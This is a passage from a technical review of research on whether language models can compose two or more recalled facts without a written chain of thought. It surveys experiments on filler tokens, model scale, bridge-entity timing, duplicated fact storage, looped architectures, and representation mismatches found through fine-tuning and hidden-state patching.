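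A related experiment better isolates the second hop. Greenblatt asked models for the sum of two recalled numbers, such as the atomic number of uranium and Euler's age at death. Opus 4.5 got 85.7% of these sums right and Gemini 3 Pro got 89.0%. He then asked for the element whose atomic number equals such a sum, which adds one familiar lookup. Accuracy fell to 7.3% for Opus 4.5 and 36.0% for Gemini 3 Pro. The two sets of questions use slightly different facts, but the size of the drop suggests that the models could usually work out the number and then failed to use it to find the element.

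#### Filler tokens

The headline scores depend partly on filler tokens, which are tokens with no useful content placed between the question and the answer. Greenblatt used the numbers from 1 to 300:

| Model | Two hops, no filler | Two hops, filler | Three hops, no filler | Three hops, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |

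Counting to 300 gives no information about technetium, so the reasoning is still latent. But the model computes hidden states for every filler token and can use all of them to answer. Filler doesn't explain the gap between generations, since Gemini 3 Pro was already far ahead of GPT-4 without it. The ability to use filler is also fairly new. According to *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, an earlier post by Greenblatt, models released before 2024 gained nothing from it.

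*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) examined these positions in two open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. On two-hop questions, such as the last letter of the capital of the Indian state of Haryana, filler raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 61% to 70% and Kimi's from 69% to 75%. Filler helped only when it came after the question. In a simpler task, adding a given number to a recalled fact, the researchers replaced the model's stored information at the filler positions with information from a different question. The model's output then shifted toward the other question's answer, and in 13% of cases the model gave that answer. This shows that part of the computation took place at the filler positions. When DeepSeek failed to add two recalled facts, both facts were still readable at the filler positions but their sum was not.

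#### Could Gemini have been reasoning out of view?

Google doesn't let users switch off Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning. To avoid it, Greenblatt supplied the start of the model's reply through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, and marked an answer wrong if any reasoning came back with it. He also limited responses to 20 tokens, though raising the limit made little difference. If Gemini sometimes reasoned and OpenRouter didn't return the text, the scores would be too high. Greenblatt put the chance of a serious overestimate from this kind of problem at slightly under 10%. Gemini's near-chance score on four-hop questions is evidence against hidden reasoning, which should have raised that score too.

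### Why newer does not mean larger

The rise from GPT-4 to Gemini 3 Pro may not be an effect of scale. OpenAI and Google have not disclosed how many parameters these models have, and training data, training methods and architecture also changed between the two. A newer model could be smaller than its predecessor and still do better because its training texts combined facts more often.

Newer models don't always do better either. Anthropic's Opus 4 beat its later Opus 4.5 on Greenblatt's questions. Anthropic hasn't published either model's size, so the reason could be a smaller network, different training or something else. Scores also depend on which facts are tested. On a subset of better-known facts, Opus 4's score rose from 31% to 52%, while Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 60% to 53%.

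Astra's results are even harder to interpret. OpenAI's system card gives no parameter count, and Astra reportedly runs each token through some of its layers more than once. If so, it can do more steps of computation per token without more parameters, and its lead over Sol may come more from that design than from size.

Even a published parameter count can be ambiguous. Kimi K2 has more parameters than DeepSeek V3 (about 1 trillion against 671 billion) but uses fewer of them for each token (about 32 billion against 37 billion). Without filler, Kimi did better than DeepSeek on the two-hop letter questions (69% against 61%) and worse on systems of equations (18% against 31%).

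The best evidence about the effect of size comes from model families with published parameter counts, such as the Mistral and Qwen models in SOCRATES and the Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models that Khandelwal and Pavlick tested. In these families, larger models generally compose facts better, but the gains are modest in SOCRATES and shrink among the largest Llama models. Nobody has yet shown that size alone produced the much bigger gains in Gemini 3 Pro and Astra.

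## Experiments on why the second hop fails

To find out why two-hop reasoning fails, researchers have read and replaced hidden states, trained small models from scratch, and taught large models invented facts. They have proposed four main explanations: the model works out the bridge entity too late, its later layers lack the fact needed for the second hop, its training never prepared it to combine the facts, or it holds the bridge entity in a form that the second hop can't use. These explanations overlap, but they differ in how much a larger model should help. Much of the evidence comes from small or fine-tuned models, which may fail for different reasons than ordinary pretrained models.

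### Timing: the bridge entity may come too late

A model's layers run in a fixed order, once for each token. If a 32-layer model works out only at layer 25 that John Lennon performed "Imagine", it has seven layers left to identify his wife. Biran, Yang and colleagues looked for this problem in six pretrained models. They used Patchscopes, which Yang's group also used on Mistral 7B, and found the bridge entity in early layers, where the logit lens did not rank it among the top tokens. The answer appeared in later layers, at the end of the prompt.

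| Model | Layers | Average layer where bridge first appears | Average layer where answer first appears | Failures fixed by back-patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 16.2 | 41–42% |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 16.9 | 32–36% |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 13.5 | 39–47% |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 30.7 | 57–58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 14.1 | 56–66% |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 13.5 | 62–63% |

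The layer averages are for prompts that the models completed correctly. Biran and colleagues also studied failures in which the model knew both single facts. Using Patchscopes, they found the bridge entity in 41% to 78% of these failures, about as often as in the successes, so the first hop was often not the problem. In four of the six models, the bridge entity appeared later in failures than in successes, but the average delay was never more than three layers.

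In the back-patching experiment (last column), the researchers saved a hidden state from a later layer, ran the same prompt again and inserted the saved state at an earlier layer. The model could then use its early layers on information that had first been available only in later layers. The two figures in each range come from doing this at the end of the descriptive mention and at the end of the prompt.

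A failure counted as fixed if any pair of layers gave the right answer, and a 40-layer model has 780 possible pairs. The percentages therefore measure how many failures at least one pair can fix, not the accuracy anyone could get in practice, and a few of the fixes may be luck. Biran and colleagues said back-patching would become practical only if someone could choose the layers in advance.

Extra depth did not remove the failures that back-patching can fix. LLaMA 3 70B has about 53 layers left after the bridge entity first appears, compared with about 23 for LLaMA 3 8B, yet back-patching still fixed more than half of the 70B model's sampled failures. If running out of layers were the only problem, larger models should do better, because they are usually deeper. Perhaps the later layers lacked the right facts.

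#### When the answer appears first

The order of the hops also varies more between cases than these averages show. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, used Patchscopes on GPT-J-6B and Llama 3 8B with questions of two to four hops. For two-hop questions, the bridge entity appeared in an earlier layer than the answer on average. But in Llama 3 8B, the answer appeared first in 37% of the individual cases that they could compare. For four-hop questions, the share was 70%.

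According to Liu and colleagues, early layers loosely recall many related entities, including possible answers, and later layers select among them. They concluded that models don't work strictly hop by hop. Back-patching would then work by strengthening this early recall, not by providing more layers to process a bridge entity that was resolved late.

The inversions are weaker evidence against sequential reasoning than one might expect from their number. Patchscopes is noisy in early layers, where it can produce a common country or city that happens to match the answer. The average inversion for four-hop questions in Llama 3 8B remained after the researchers filtered for such noise, but with one filter the gap was only 0.2 layers. Disrupting the early layers at the end of the prompt also had much less effect on that model's answers than disrupting them at the subject, so an answer that is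 readable early may contribute little to the output. Liu and colleagues did not test larger models, so their results don't show whether inversions become rarer with size.

### Storage: the second hop may need its own copy of the fact

Suppose a model stores the name of Lennon's wife only in layer 10 but identifies Lennon at layer 15. Layer 10 has already run by then, so the second hop can't use the fact stored there. The model needs another copy in a layer after layer 15.

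Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, found this arrangement in an eight-layer model trained from scratch on invented facts. They taught it every fact individually, but used only 95% of them in two-hop training examples. The model learned to combine those facts in new ways after about 50 times as many steps as it needed to fit the training data. It never learned to combine the other 5%, even after 2 million steps. The lower layers did the first hop and the upper layers the second, and the upper layers held only facts that had served as second hops in training. Wang and colleagues suggested that this might explain why Yang's group had found strong evidence only for the first hop.

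Johnston, Sanz and Belrose (2025), in *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, tested the idea by measuring capacity. Earlier research had found that a fully trained model can store about 2 bits of factual information per parameter. The size of the smallest model that can learn a dataset therefore hints at how many times it stores each fact. For illustration, take 1,000 people with 17 relations each, such as "boss" or "best friend". Naming one person out of 1,000 takes about 10 bits, so all the relations take about 170,000 bits:

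| Method of answering two-hop questions | Bits needed | Parameters needed at 2 bits each |
|---|---|---|
| Store each fact once and reuse it | 170,000 | 85,000 |
| Store each fact twice, once for each hop | 340,000 | 170,000 |
| Store every two-hop answer separately | 2.9 million | 1.4 million |

Johnston and colleagues at EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, trained models with 250,000 to 15 million parameters on similar invented people. Without a chain of thought, the results fitted two copies better than either alternative. With a chain of thought, they fitted a single copy, as expected if the model can write out the bridge entity and start again from its first layer. The models also failed whenever a question used a fact in a position where it had never appeared in a two-hop training question, even though they had seen every fact on its own.

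The fit was only approximate, and the single-hop models in the same series stored closer to 1.6 bits per parameter than to 2. Simple classifiers trained on the hidden states recovered the bridge entity no better from models that seemed to combine facts than from models that had memorized answers. Johnston and colleagues did not know whether real language models run into such capacity limits.

#### Which hop needs the training

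Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, separated the requirements of the two hops. Their eight-layer model learned all the single facts, but some never appeared in a two-hop training example. The last column is for a version that ran the same four layers twice:

| First fact used in two-hop training | Second fact used in two-hop training | Standard model | Looped model |
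|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Perfect | 100% |
| No | Yes | Improves late in training | 97% |
| Yes | No | Near chance | 97% |
| No | No | Near chance | 84% |

So the standard model could handle a new first hop but not a new second hop. Zhang and colleagues' explanation differs slightly from the two-copies account. They argue that when the model answers a single-hop question, its lower layers find the answer and its upper layers only convert it into output, so the upper layers get no practice at looking up that fact from a bridge entity. When they trained just the upper layers on the missing facts, using hidden states as input, accuracy on the failing combinations rose substantially. The two-copies account explains this result equally well, because the extra training may have created the missing second copy.

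On either account, size alone is not enough to fix the second hop. A larger model has room for more copies, but training must also put the right facts in the upper layers. Wang and colleagues found that larger versions of their model learned faster but failed on the same combinations. The GPT-2 models that stayed at 1% on two-hop questions at every size also fit this pattern. But all of these models are small, and ordinary pretraining text may use many facts as second hops.

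#### Running the same layers twice

A looped model needs only one copy of a fact, because the layers that store it run again after the first hop. The looped model in the table did far better for this reason. It kept much of the advantage on natural-language facts from Wikidata, scoring 66% when neither fact had appeared in two-hop training. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026) reports a similar benefit for a four-layer model.

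But looping doesn't always work. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) tested models on questions whose bridge entities had never served as bridges in training. A plain looped model and an ordinary eight-layer model both scored 1.2% or lower. The eight-layer model had nearly twice as many parameters, so greater size did not make up for the missing second-hop training. The other looped models may have done better because of their training mix, which had about seven two-hop examples per single fact, compared with two or four in Zhang and Chen's experiments.

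Zhang and Chen then built a looped model that converts its prediction of the bridge entity back into a token embedding, the vector the model uses to represent a word as input. When they trained this model to predict only the answers, its accuracy reached about 99% and stayed there. When they trained it to predict every token, as language models are trained, average accuracy peaked at 78% and ended at 49%. The model could still recall both single facts and usually found the right bridge entity. Giving it the correct bridge embedding raised accuracy by at most 18 percentage points, so most of the loss was in the second hop. The researchers could not fully explain the decline, but it shows that a small model can lose the ability to make the second hop while retaining the fact and the bridge entity it needs.

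Evidence from pretrained looped models is more limited. Ouro, a family of such models, runs all its layers four times. In *Cross-Loop Query Handoff*, Mu and Wang (2026) gave two Ouro models facts in the prompt and asked questions such as "What color is in Bob's box?" Between the first and third passes, accuracy rose from 58% to 94% in the 1.4B model and from 65% to over 99% in the 2.6B model.

They also copied the third pass's queries, the vectors that determine which information attention retrieves for a token, into the first pass. This fixed 90% and 97% of the errors that the third pass would have corrected, compared with 24% and 21% when the queries came from another question. Unlike back-patching, the method used the same layers for every question. On natural questions, though, it helped less in the larger model and not at all in the smaller one. The main experiment also provides little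 evidence about how the model stores facts, because the prompt contained them.

According to *Tying the Loop* (2026), Ouro's developers found that looping leaves storage at about 2 bits per parameter but preserves or improves multi-hop reasoning. If so, reusing layers can help where extra storage would not.

### Training: how the model learned the facts

Balesni and colleagues tested composition in much larger models by fine-tuning them on invented facts, which rules out answers memorized in pretraining. One fact might be that Russ is married to Hay, and another that Hay was born in a city called Showing. They used 693 such pairs, and the training data included example two-hop questions for 450 of them. They then tested whether the models could combine the facts in each of the other 243 pairs.

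Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o all learned the individual facts and could combine them with a chain of thought. Without a chain of thought, all four did no better than chance. The two open models assigned the right answer no higher probability than an answer taken at random from another question.

The researchers then tried to remove the obstacles that the timing and storage accounts describe. In Llama 3 8B, they trained the first facts into layers 0–12 and the second facts into layers 12–24, but accuracy stayed close to chance. They had already argued that wrong layer order could not be the whole problem, since facts placed at random would be in the right order about half the time. They also rewarded the model for representing the bridge entity at layer 10, which it learned to do for the training examples but not for new ones. These failures are evidence against layer order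 as the only cause in fine-tuned models. They are weaker evidence about pretrained models, which learn facts from far more varied text.

Llama 3 8B did score above chance at composing two facts when both were in the prompt, or when they had always appeared in the same training document. The shared-document result is weak evidence of two-hop reasoning, because the model could have learned to associate Russ directly with Showing.

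The clearest success came from combining an invented fact with a natural one. For example, Balesni and colleagues taught Llama 3 8B the favorite programming languages of fictional people, then asked who had created a given person's favorite language. Across 17 such sets of facts, the model answered about 20% of the two-hop questions correctly. It knew the natural facts about 65% of the time, so it combined roughly three in ten of the pairs it could have. It could not have learned these answers directly from any text. Pretraining may have stored the natural facts in a way that makes them easier to use in a second hop, but the experiment did not test this.

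GPT-4o did no better than the smaller models at combining two invented facts. On real-world questions, the gap in accuracy with and without a chain of thought seemed to narrow in larger models, but memorized answers could explain this. Balesni and colleagues wrote that it "remains unclear how this ability scales with model size."

### Form: the second hop may not be able to use the bridge entity

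Balesni and colleagues also suggested a cause for the failures they observed. When a model learns that Russ is married to Hay, it learns to produce "Hay" as an output, but when it learns where Hay was born, it learns to use "Hay" as an input. A chain of thought links the two because the model writes the name and then reads it. Without that step, the network may not be able to use the output form of "Hay" as an input. *Feature Resemblance* (2026) proves a version of this for a simplified model, which can't link the two forms unless its training includes examples that map an entity to itself.

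When Zhang and Chen's looped model passed on the bridge entity as an ordinary hidden state instead of a token embedding, accuracy on new bridges fell from 99% to 2%. The model still identified the right bridge entity at least 99.9% of the time.

Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, found a similar mismatch in three fine-tuned models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Shi taught them altered facts, such as a new country of citizenship for a real person, and then asked for that country's head of state. The models could state the new country but often answered as if the person still had the old one. Using 213 such questions, Shi replaced the hidden state at the end of "the country of citizenship of" the person with the state that the original model has when it reads the new country's name in a neutral sentence. Before this change, the fine-tuned models answered 21% to 28% correctly,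 depending on the training method. The table gives the results after it, alongside those for the original models on the same chains of facts:

| Accuracy | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, bridge replaced | 54–55% | 35–45% | 45–51% |
| Original model, no change | 51% | 43% | 45% |
| Original model, bridge replaced | 68% | 57% | 58% |

Inserting the old country or an unrelated one gave at most 20%, so the choice of country mattered. Shi's conclusion that fine-tuning leaves the second hop intact and gives it the wrong bridge is slightly too strong. The repaired models roughly matched the original models' normal accuracy but fell short of what the same replacement achieved in the original models, so fine-tuning may also have done some damage to the second hop.

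In a separate test on original models, inserting the bridge entity worked only in the early and middle layers. The entity must therefore be in a usable form early enough for the second hop to use it.

Shi then trained models to represent each new bridge entity as they would if they had read its name. On the 213 questions, this raised accuracy from 30% to between 62% and 71%. On Balesni and colleagues' questions about fictional people and real entities, Llama-3-8B's accuracy rose from 17% to 49%. The ceiling was 67%, its accuracy when the question named the real entity.

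These gains mainly concern facts that a model learns after pretraining. The last row of the table is better evidence about ordinary pretrained models, because it shows that they also combine their own facts more often when they get the bridge entity in the form they use for inputs. Results from Zhang and colleagues' small models support this. In their looped model, the hidden state for a bridge entity closely resembled the one for the same entity as an input (a cosine similarity of 0.81, where 1 means the same direction). In the standard model, the similarity was about zero.

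A larger model doesn't automatically fix the mismatch. After plain fine-tuning, accuracy rose only from 30% for the 7B version of Qwen2.5 to 38% for the 14B version. The original models, using their own facts, scored 54% and 61%. Shi's training method raised the 7B model to 71%, well above the 38% that the 14B model reached with plain fine-tuning.

This account also raises a question about the flat second hop in Yang's 2024 paper. The gradient test there strengthened "Stevie" as a likely next word, which is the bridge entity's output form. When Shi trained bridge entities toward their output form, accuracy was only 22% to 23%, lower than with plain fine-tuning. If LLaMA-2 behaves the same way, the gradient test may have strengthened the bridge entity in a form that the second hop hardly uses, in which case the result would understate what larger models can do with a usable bridge. Repeating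 the test with a nudge toward the model's state after reading "Stevie Wonder" would help settle this.
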